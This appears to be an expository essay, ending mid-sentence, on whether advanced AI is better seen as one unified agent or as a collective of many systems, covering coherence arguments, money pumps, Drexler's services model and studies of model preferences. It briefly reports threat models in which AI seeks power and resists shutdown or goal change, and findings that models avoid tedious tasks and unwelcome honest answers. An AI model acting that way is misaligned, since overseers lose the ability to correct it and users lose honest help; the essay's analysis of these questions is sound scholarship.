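# Collective intelligence without unified agency: is advanced AI better understood as a civilisation or as a single agent?

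## What is a unified agent, and what is a collective intelligence?

Collective intelligence without unified agency is the ability of a group to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, even though no single will directs the group. Markets and scientific communities are the standard examples. There are two rival pictures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the older picture, advanced AI is a single agent, a very capable system that consistently pursues one set of goals. In the other, it is closer to a civilisation with collective intelligence, in which many AI systems trade, argue, copy and check one another, and the impressive results come from the whole arrangement. The two pictures lead to different worries and remedies. People who argue over them also tend to use "agent" and "collective" in several senses at once, which makes it hard to tell where they disagree.

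### Agents and expected utility

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, based on what it believes. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) splits this into three conditions: the system has states that represent how things are (its beliefs), it has states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and it can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. For example, wanting tea and believing there is some in the kitchen together explain why someone walks there. These conditions don't require a body or a conscious mind, so an animal or a robot can qualify. List also uses a rough practical test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to treat the thing as if it had beliefs and goals and see whether that helps to predict what it does. This helps with a dog, but physics is a better way to predict what a volcano will do.

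A unified agent is an agent whose parts all serve one consistent set of goals and act on one set of beliefs. Its idealised form is the expected-utility maximiser, which scores every possible outcome, weights each score by the probability of that outcome, and picks the action with the highest total. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes the expected utility of an action *a* as:

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*), summed over every possible state of the world *s*

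Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in the state *s*, meaning how probable the agent thinks *s* is. U(*s*, *a*) is the utility, or desirability, of the outcome of doing *a* when the world is in state *s*.

An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80% might assign a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 7 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, while carrying it has a utility of 7 whether or not it rains. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore carries the umbrella, and would do so at any chance of rain above 30%.

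Few real agents do such sums, and the theory does not require them to. Mathematicians have proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, will behave *as if* it were maximising expected utility:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
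- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives when the agent faces the same chance of getting some third thing instead of either.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, the agent will gamble on A at the risk of C when the odds are good enough, and will stick with B when they are bad enough.

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of goals. An agent that satisfies all four axioms is coherent in the strictest sense.

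### The money pump

Incoherent preferences can cost an agent money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic pays the dean $20 to swap it for an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the salary is so much higher. The academic then pays another $20 for an associate professorship at $5,500, which carries more prestige for slightly less money, and a third $20 to return to the full professorship for the same reason. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean is suggesting the assistant professorship again. The academic preferred each new position to the one before it, but these preferences form a cycle: full over associate, associate over assistant, and assistant over full.

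An academic who foresaw the whole sequence would do better. They would realise that accepting the associate post leads to paying for the full professorship, and would stop at the assistant professorship. Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers. The dean now begins by offering to settle the full professorship in return for a bribe. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if they refuse that too, they choose between the assistant post and the full professorship. The academic reasons backwards. At the last choice they would take the assistant post, so at the middle one they would take the associate post, which they prefer to the assistant post. They also prefer a full professorship minus the bribe to the associate post, so they pay at the outset. Foresight therefore leads them to pay for a post they could have kept for free.

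Writers on AI safety turned this into a prediction about machines, using an argument that dates back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2007. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs it with two premises. The first is that an agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some way it cares about and better in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI will not choose such strategies. The conclusion is that advanced AI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Those who accept the argument usually also expect such an AI to seek power and resources, and to resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

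Thornley rejects the first premise, and the objection concerns the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. Often the extra dollar makes no difference, and then the agent has a gap in its preferences, which completeness forbids. A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. The agent can protect itself by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. Since it has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, this policy never makes it act against its preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so the objection affects those arguments too.

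Bales suspects that the argument for completeness does work when the aim is only to predict behaviour, but finds other problems. Nobody has produced a true money pump for continuity, though Gustafsson offers something close. A money pump also does no harm unless someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the trades. People are usually exploited through fraud, threats or superior information, which work just as well against a perfectly coherent agent. Coherence also takes computation and development effort that could have gone elsewhere. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation probably makes advanced AI more coherent than it would otherwise be, by an unknown amount. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches much the same view.

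That seems about right, and it is much weaker than the claim that capable systems must end up as unified agents. The argument also assumes that the losses come from a single budget. If the $60 had passed between two members of the same group, the group would have lost nothing, and it is not obvious that anything would push it to make its preferences consistent. Bales also cautions that an observer who is free to choose the credences and utilities can fit the expected utility formula to any behaviour, so "it maximises expected utility" predicts little until someone specifies the utilities.

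### Collective intelligence, group agents and ecosystems

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to achieve what its best member could not achieve alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, put the condition in symbols:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(*x*)

Here fᵢ(*x*) is what member *i* produces alone on the problem *x*, and g is what the group produces when its members interact in the manner I. The group must do better than its best member. Five students who score between 40 and 60 on an exam alone, and 55 together, beat most of their individual scores but still fail the condition. The term I matters as much as talent does, because members who never read one another's work are just separate individuals. Li and colleagues also require that the group manage without a fixed hierarchy or protocol, because they wanted to know whether collective intelligence had arisen unprompted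 among the two million AI agents on a social platform called MoltBook, which it had not. That extra requirement would rule out every army and company, so the definition without it is more useful for comparing institutions.

The condition concerns only results, and leaves open whether the group is itself an agent. A group agent is a group organised so that it holds beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. List counts companies, courts, universities and states as group agents, because he thinks social scientists cannot explain what these bodies do without treating them as agents with aims. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, since treating them as having a common purpose does not help explain what they do. Workers on strike are not a group agent either. They cooperate and may share an intention, but in List's view the agents are still the individual workers. Members of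 a group agent may disagree strongly about its direction, as long as outsiders still need to treat the whole as an agent to make sense of it.

In an ecosystem of agents, many agents interact through exchange, rules, competition or imitation, but they form no such whole, share no common goal and have no one in charge. *Kinds of Order in Society* (Hayek 1981, first published in 1964) gives the classic account of how order can arise in such conditions. Somebody makes an organisation by arranging its parts according to a plan, whereas a spontaneous order forms as each part responds to its own circumstances under shared rules. Iron filings near a magnet behave like this, and an observer can predict their general shape without knowing where any one filing will end up. In a society, the shared rules include law as well as norms, which are shared expectations about behaviour that members follow and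 enforce on one another. Hayek did not think that every spontaneous order is good. People who each try to earn more will produce some pattern, but whether it benefits them depends on the morals and the law that constrain them.

A group can therefore have either collective intelligence or group agency without the other. For example, a committee may have settled aims and act on them as one body, yet make worse decisions than its wisest member would have made alone. A market can supply a city with food even though it may have no aims.

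### Four tests of unity

Four questions help to place a real collective between the unified agent and the ecosystem: whether its members share goals, whether they share beliefs, whether a centre directs them, and whether they give up their own interests for the whole.

An army scores high on most of these. A high command sets its goals, orders bind everyone below, and soldiers accept a risk of death for an advantage they may never enjoy. Yet armies also maintain military courts and punish deserters, which suggests that soldiers' devotion to the whole is not always enough. An army is weakest on shared belief, because a captain at the front knows things that headquarters does not. A sensible commander therefore tells the captain which hill to take and lets the captain choose the route. Hayek saw this as a general problem for organisers, who want subordinates to use knowledge the organisers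 lack and so have to rely more on rules than on specific commands.

A company is harder to classify, and scholars disagree about it. List thinks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being does. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling took the opposite view in 1976. "The firm is not an individual", they wrote; it is a legal fiction that links contracts among people whose aims conflict. *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* (Gindis, 2020) shows that the definition was partly a reply to the public debate of the 1970s over whether corporations have social responsibilities. That gave it a polemical edge, but the analysis behind it is sober. Managers who own only part of a firm have somewhat different interests from its shareholders, as shareholders do from its bondholders.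 The parties spend money on monitoring and reassuring one another, and still lose something to these conflicts. Jensen and Meckling called the total "agency costs", and one can read it as what a company loses by not being fully unified.

Both sides may be right about different things, since List asks what best explains the company's conduct from outside, while Jensen and Meckling looked at the people within. On the four tests, a company has a centre, an official goal and a common set of accounts, but it gets its members' effort largely by paying them. Even the centre may be inconsistent. As Bales points out, many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of cycle that ruined the academic, yet their companies seem to survive it.

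A city's food supply fails all four tests, or very nearly. In a chapter that Econlib publishes as *There Are No Absolute Principles*, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat recalled thinking, on a visit to Paris, that a million people would die within days if provisions stopped arriving. No office arranged the deliveries, and anyone who wanted to control the outcome would have found no one in charge of it. Bastiat's explanation, quoted by Mises Wire, was individual interest, left free to act. The farmer, the carter and the baker each want an income, and none of them needs to know how many loaves Paris will eat tomorrow. Prices carry a little of that knowledge from one to the next.

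Unity comes in different kinds and degrees, so a collective can have much of one kind and little of another. The most centrally directed case would be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

### Where AI could be "many"

The claim that advanced AI will be many things and not one can refer to three different places.

Collective intelligence can refer to parts inside one model. An AI model is a single trained network, but it may contain components that push its behaviour in different directions, much as a person can want to quit smoking and also want a cigarette. The test of shared goals then applies to those components.

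An AI collective can consist of instances of one model. An instance is one running copy, with its own task and its own memory of the work so far. A company can run thousands at once. They start with the same training, and so presumably with similar dispositions and the same general knowledge. But each sees only its own piece of the work, so their beliefs can diverge even if their goals do not. Their similarity also exposes them to correlated failure, in which many agents make the same error because they share a model, training data or a situation. For example, if one instance misreads a certain kind of instruction, the others are likely to misread it too.

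Or it can refer to systems with different owners, such as a buyer's agent haggling with a seller's, or the AI systems of rival firms and governments. This case most resembles the Paris food supply, though systems with different owners can still fail together when they are built on the same model.

The answer for one of these places may not hold for the others. A million instances under tight central direction might act as a unified agent even if the model they all run is internally divided. Arguments for "many" often use evidence about one place to support a conclusion about another.

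The table sets the two pictures side by side in their pure forms.

| | Unified agent | Ecosystem of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goals lie | In the one system, as a single consistent set | In the separate agents; the whole has none of its own |
| How the system fails | It pursues a wrong goal competently, gathers power and resists correction | Each agent acts sensibly by its own lights and the sum does harm, or many agents make the same error together |
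| Where one would intervene | In the agent itself: its goals, its training, the means to shut it down | In the rules, norms and incentives between agents, which shape the general pattern but not each outcome |

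## Why might advanced AI be many systems rather than one?

The idea that intelligence comes from many limited parts is older than today's AI industry. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a single mind consists of many simple processes, none of which is intelligent on its own. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Miller and Drexler proposed something similar for separate programs with separate owners, which would trade with one another.

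In Miller and Drexler's design, every piece of storage space and processor time has an owner, who charges the programs that use it. Each program passes its costs on to whomever it serves, perhaps with a royalty on top, and the person at the end of the chain pays for everything. The only rule a program needs is to sell its output for more than its inputs cost. They reasoned that knowledge about which jobs matter most is scattered among thousands of programmers, and that prices can make good use of it, as Hayek had argued about human economies, while an operating system with fixed rules cannot. They concluded that large computer systems would work better as markets than under a central plan.

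Miller and Drexler expected small programs to group into "firms" rather than trade over every job, leaving "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Negotiation and bookkeeping use resources every time, and for a small enough job they would use more than the job itself. The economist Ronald Coase had used such costs to explain why firms exist. The size of the islands depends on whether trade or central direction uses fewer resources. Several later arguments for many systems depend on the same comparison, which may not always favour trade.

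### Comprehensive AI Services

Thirty years later, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) set out the most developed version of the idea, a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Superintelligence is AI whose abilities far exceed those of people. Writers had mostly imagined it as an agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do roughly any intellectual task a person can, which would then rewrite its own code and grow ever more capable. Drexler thought this picture borrowed too much from biology. An animal has to learn, act and survive in one body, whereas engineers can separate these functions. They can train a system, freeze it, run it only when someone has a job for it, and do the next round of learning elsewhere.

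In Drexler's model, people make AI systems through research and development and use them for tasks such as translation, web search or steering a car. He calls these services. Over time, the range of services widens until it covers nearly everything people want done, including developing new services. Together, the services would then have general intelligence, but no single system would be "the AGI".

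Each service has a limited task. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. It might need superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering to translate well, but it would have no use for money or self-preservation, because neither improves the translation. Drexler draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on which goals it could have. He points out that a brilliant machine could therefore have small goals that end when the job does, although people usually cite the thesis as a warning that such a machine could have terrible goals.

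The model also has to explain how AI could improve itself quickly without a self-improving agent. Drexler's argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

The feedback then runs through the whole development process. One system searches for better network designs, another helps to design chips, and others build tests or monitor products already in use. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, can gather data from an entire fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, train an improved version of the driving software centrally, test it, and send it to every car, without any car rewriting itself. Drexler argues that putting this whole process into one autonomous agent would make the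 system harder to build and no more useful.

Agents still exist in this picture, as one kind of product among others. Drexler accepts that someone could assemble services into a dangerous unified agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it. But he claims that nobody would need a unified agent to get the benefits of superintelligence.

Drexler argues that coherence arguments do not show that the pool of services would amount to one expected-utility maximiser. The axioms of rational choice place few constraints on a single service, and a system that acts only once satisfies them trivially because it cannot reveal inconsistent preferences. A group of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. There is no standard way to sum the utilities of different agents, and game theory has many cases in which rational agents reach a result that all of them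 like less than an available alternative. A client can also set services against each other by asking one to propose a plan and a competitor to find its flaws, an option that modelling the two as a single agent leaves out.

This shows that a system of services need not be a unified agent, but whether it would stay that way depends on what people choose to build. Drexler offers the model partly as a description of how AI develops and partly as advice to keep developing it that way, so the advice could be good even if the description is wrong.

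### General models and indivisible tasks

Part of Drexler's description turned out to be wrong. He expected translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy to run on largely separate systems. Developers instead built foundation models, large networks that they train once on very broad data and then adapt to particular uses.

Cost is largely why developers adapt one general model to many tasks instead of training a separate model for each. Suppose a company wants to automate a thousand tasks. Training a separate model for each at $100 million would cost $100 billion. Training one general model for $10 billion and adapting it to each task for another $5 million would cost $15 billion, and the saving would grow with every further task. Few companies can afford the initial $10 billion, so the business becomes concentrated among those that can. Most services are then built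 on one of a few models, and a flaw in one of those models can cause many services to fail together.

Defenders of the services model can fairly reply that a general model makes specialised services cheaper to produce. A developer can turn it into a legal assistant or a code reviewer with some extra training, or even just with instructions, and can shrink the adapted model so that it costs less to run. The economy might then contain thousands of services with limited tasks, built on only a handful of underlying models. This supports the claim about what AI does for its clients, but it gives less support to Drexler's belief that broad ability would be hard to fit into one system, because a foundation model is a single system with broad ability.

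Foundation models have largely vindicated an objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that services would remain competitive after that. He argued that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services also need the same faculties, it is more efficient to combine those services into one system, especially if that system can learn new tasks quickly.

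Ngo also argued that many tasks do not divide neatly. To write the critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it along the way. It is hard to see how an "understanding" service would pass that impression to an "essay-writing" service. Ngo did not rule out modules in a capable AI, but argued that developers who insist on modules with roles that people can understand will lose to developers who let training find the structure. Today's developers do divide large jobs among several AI agents, but they can give all of those agents the same general model instead of building a separate system for each faculty, such as understanding or writing.

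The strongest objection to the view that advanced AI will be many systems is that something has to coordinate the services. For a new and complicated task, an overseer must choose the right services, combine them, and monitor the result for as long as the plan takes, which requires broad knowledge of the world and long-range planning. If the overseer has goals, it can use every service available to it to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would also build the overseer from limited services. If so, they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one, and neither has settled the question. A human overseer might also be replaced, because a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategy. The company may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value, which Drexler agreed would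 be dangerous.

Ngo also expected unified agents, once built, to overtake any collection of services, because their internal structure would be more efficient and they would work harder at improving themselves. Ngo was less confident about the part of the argument that relied on this forecast.

### Do tools turn into agents?

Critics also question whether AI with no goals of its own could survive competition. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool". A tool works out which action would score best by some measure and shows the answer to a user, whereas an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it proposes a route that the driver can ignore.

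The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. People mostly want things done for them, not advice on how to do them, and a person who has to approve each step slows everything down. Suppose a machine takes nine seconds to make a decision and a person takes one second to check it. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the check takes up more than half of the total time, and no further improvement to the machine can bring the total below one second. In high-frequency trading, a firm that accepted such a delay would lose to firms that did not.

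The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players team up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human mainly picked among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. The human role has since shrunk to preparing openings.

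The second reason is that agents may be more intelligent. A system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next, and how long to spend on a hard question. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts to results as they come in can often reach an answer with far fewer patients than a fixed design. Gwern also gives a simple proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice. As Gwern notes, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also doesn't account for the cost of building the agent or the harm it may do while learning.

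For a time there was a good answer to the second argument, because language models got most of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, and the part that turned predictions into actions was comparatively small. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later stages of training, which include practice on artificial tasks with rewards for success, have started to use as much computing power as text prediction, or more. Events have also supported the economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI risk, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense.

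So Gwern's prediction looks right, but it is a much stronger argument against services without goals than against many systems. Competition gives each company a reason to let its AI act, but it doesn't give a buyer a reason to merge its agent with the seller's. Gwern's argument is therefore consistent with a market of a million autonomous traders. A single agent would require a further step, such as Ngo's overseer or a company whose agents outcompete all the others.

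### The patchwork thesis

People who have recently argued for many systems rather than one mostly accept that those systems will be agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that could together do everything a person routinely does, even though no single agent in it could.

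One premise is that AI abilities are uneven. A model may reason at the level of a doctoral student on one problem and make a basic mistake on an easier one. Agents also differ in their tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, remember and act. Scaffolding often makes an agent better at one kind of work and worse at others. If agents can find and instruct one another, each can pass on the work it does badly, and together they may cover the full range of human tasks.

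Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that four agents produce together and none could produce alone. Agent A receives the request and sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A summarises the results.

The argument also assumes that the best model available is far too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Demand would then sustain many different agents and systems that route each job to a suitable one. On this view AGI would be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly organise and check the work. People could also do some of the jobs themselves. If the agents set the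 objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as AGI in a weaker sense.

How soon this might happen depends partly on the cost of connecting agents. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent help agents use outside tools and communicate with one another. The network will be sparse if connecting and deploying agents stays expensive, but it could become dense very quickly if the cost falls close to zero. General ability might build up gradually, or it might arrive suddenly when someone introduces a coordinating program that is much better at dividing work among agents. People might not notice at first, because no individual system would have passed a test for AGI.

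The financial report is a weak example, though, because a general model with a search tool and a way to run code can now play all four roles. The group then does nothing that its best member could not do alone. The thesis depends on a period when single agents are not yet general but networks of them are, and that period may be short or may never come. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most individual models could handle software tasks of less than three hours. METR, which tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Both figures are the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The economic premise is stronger, because a company may prefer a cheap specialist even when a generalist could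 do the job.

Tomašev and colleagues allow that the agents in a patchwork might trade in a market, but might also form group agents, such as fully automated companies. They point out that digital agents can be copies of one model and can exchange information very fast, and that a coordinator could deal with every one of them directly. These advantages make both trade and central direction easier.

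### Intelligence as a social achievement

Two papers from 2026 use the history of intelligence to argue that advanced AI might be many systems rather than one. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) claims that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, not an upgrade to the individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with group size. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to coordinate over longer periods than any member could plan for. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, so the paper argues that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

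They argue that AI continues the sequence because language models learn from the written record of all this social activity. They also cite their own finding that models trained to reason begin to produce something like an internal debate. They conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and AI agents, and that the idea of a single vast mind is "almost certainly wrong".

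The history doesn't support that much confidence. The sequence has only a handful of steps, all involving creatures that could not enlarge their own brains, copy themselves or share memories directly, so better organisation was their fastest way to advance. AI developers can also train a bigger model, and have done so repeatedly. The primate example fits the argument poorly too, since the hypothesis behind it is that life in larger groups favoured larger brains. Ngo drew the opposite lesson from humans, arguing that AGI will probably pursue open-ended goals because the only general intelligence we know of is a population of individuals who each do so.

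An ability that comes from a group can also end up in an individual. A child learns language from a community and can then think alone. Similarly, a single model that has absorbed much of the written record may hold a lot of what a society knows. The example of future AI that Evans and colleagues describe most fully is an agent that copies itself, gives each copy part of a problem and recombines the results. That sounds closer to a project manager directing copies of itself than to the growing city they compare it with.

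In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They argue that the sort of AI that would make deep scientific discoveries is a group of agents that think differently, and they give three reasons. First, such a group searches more widely. The chemist Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used those constraints to build a full model. Second, a varied group is slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades most doctors thought that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential 1950s study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few researchers kept working on the bacterial theory, which proved correct. Third, a group can be cautious and bold at once. Most engineers could sensibly doubt that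 powered flight was near while the Wright brothers worked on it, but one researcher would find it hard to hold both attitudes.

Singer and Garzino Demo think these benefits carry over to AI because they come from the structure of hard problems, which have many partial solutions that look promising but don't lead to a full one. A model trained differently may not get stuck in the same place. AI agents would also avoid the personal friction that makes varied human teams difficult to run.

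Singer and Garzino Demo are strict about what counts as "many". Many current models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each piece of text to a few of the network's specialised parts. These "experts" train together towards one objective and share the same blind spots, so they do not count as many systems. Asking a model to criticise its own answer is not enough either, because the criticism will usually suffer from the same gaps in knowledge as the answer. Yet Singer and Garzino Demo also say that copies of one model can supply useful diversity if one is instructed to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist. Those copies have the same gaps too. By their own reasoning, the most important diversity comes from different training data and designs, which is also the most expensive kind.

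### Collectives as one route to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, gives collectives a smaller role. Organising many AGI agents into a collective is one of the four routes it discusses from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The others are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that speeds up AI research. The routes can run in parallel and reinforce one another. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly the ability of a median person on most intellectual tasks. To count as ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

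The argument for the collective route starts from the collective intelligence of human organisations, such as a research institute working on a problem that spans several fields. AGI agents could presumably organise too, with faster communication and as many copies as the hardware allows. A large enough collective might then be superintelligent even if each member were no cleverer than an ordinary person. Tomašev and colleagues considered agents that are not yet general, whereas this argument assumes that every member already is, so it holds even if the patchwork never comes about. However, the two papers don't provide independent support for "many", since Matija Franklin co-wrote both and much of the reasoning is the same.

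Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such a collective would be decentralised, and which form would arise in which situation. It might be an economy in which agents respond to prices, or an automated company with aims of its own. It might also have much stronger central direction than any human organisation. People take in information slowly, so large organisations need many layers of managers to pass reports up and orders down. An AGI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. Easier communication therefore changes the comparison that Miller and Drexler made between trade and command, but it isn't clear which of the two it favours.

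The report also deliberately blurs the contrast between one and many. It counts millions of instances of one model as a possible single ASI, to avoid defining where an individual ends and a collective begins. This is reasonable for asking how capable AI will become, but it leaves out the main point for someone who wants to know whether anybody is in charge.

### What today's industry bears out

Drexler's account of research and development holds up well. Genewein and colleagues list automated searches for network designs, AI help with chip design, and AI that writes research code and analyses experiments. These contributions are spread over many tasks, and none required a single system that rewrites itself entirely.

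The premise that AI would consist of many different systems is less well supported. Singer and Garzino Demo describe an industry in which companies release one flagship model after another, leaderboards rank models individually, and the best-known recipe for progress is to make a single model bigger. They think this is a mistake, but their argument is about which kind of AI would be best for discovery, and it gives little reason to expect companies to change course soon.

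The agents that developers build on top of these models vary more. Tomašev and colleagues note that they range from automated workflows for one narrow purpose to general personal assistants, with different tools and scaffolding. But much of the specialisation is shallow. Genewein and colleagues observe that members of today's AI collectives are often generalists with different instructions, and that these groups often gain efficiency from working in parallel rather than from having different skills. They say it is an open research question whether a group of near-identical models can gain much beyond that.

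The safest premise is that advanced AI will run as a very large number of instances, though many of them may be copies of the same few models. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. More advanced models may use up some of the saving, and the trend may slow, but the number of instances is still likely to be very large.

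## Is a single AI model itself a unified agent?

A language model learns from text by millions of people who wanted different things, and it can write in the manner of any of them. It may therefore not be the single unit that the debate over one agent or many usually takes it to be. If one model contains several competing points of view, a world with only one AI system could still lack a unified agent. But a million instances of a model may be closer to a single agent than their number suggests if the model's choices all fit one set of goals.

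### An argument inside one model

The internal debate that Evans and colleagues cite comes from an experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They gave the models 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects, and compared each model with a related one that had not had the same training in reasoning.

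Another AI model counted four conversational behaviours in the working: posing a question and answering it, shifting to a different perspective, setting two views against each other, and reconciling them. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was 35 percentage points more likely than its sibling's to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. The gaps for QwQ-32B were larger. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's working contained repeated objections to its own steps, while its sibling's went straight to a wrong answer.

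To test whether the habit causes good reasoning or only accompanies it, Kim and colleagues intervened on a much smaller model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature was active on words like "Oh!", where a speaker in a conversation expresses surprise or realisation. They tested the model on 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

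In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on the same game and rewarded it only for correct, properly formatted answers, not for conversation. It still began to question and contradict itself more as its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Models first trained on written dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues.

Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, say that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models. This claim is too strong, because the intervention used one small model and one arithmetic game, and strengthening the feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per problem. Kim and colleagues estimate that such habits explain only a minority of the gain, but the estimate depends on their having measured all the habits that matter. Some of the improvement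 may come from the model stopping to recheck its work, which a single reasoner can do.

The study also provides little evidence about goals. All the voices work on the same problem, and training rewards them for the same answer. A chess player who thinks "but what if the bishop takes?" is arguing with themselves but has no conflicting goals. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Either way, a unified agent could reason like this. Researchers have to look at a model's choices to find out whether it has one set of goals.

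### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models again and again which of two they would prefer. They then looked for a single scale that would explain the answers. In their method each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), because the model's answers vary from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

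P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* lies one unit above *y* and each has a spread of half a unit, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

The fit improved with scale, and larger models had fewer preference cycles of the kind that ruined the academic in the money pump. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, whereas a model that flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximiser would. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

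These were mostly stated preferences about things that would never happen to the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models, up to GPT 5.4, start work on whichever task they chose. Again, more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. The models avoided tedious work, like sorting words alphabetically, and questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks.

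Other measurements from 2026 are mixed:

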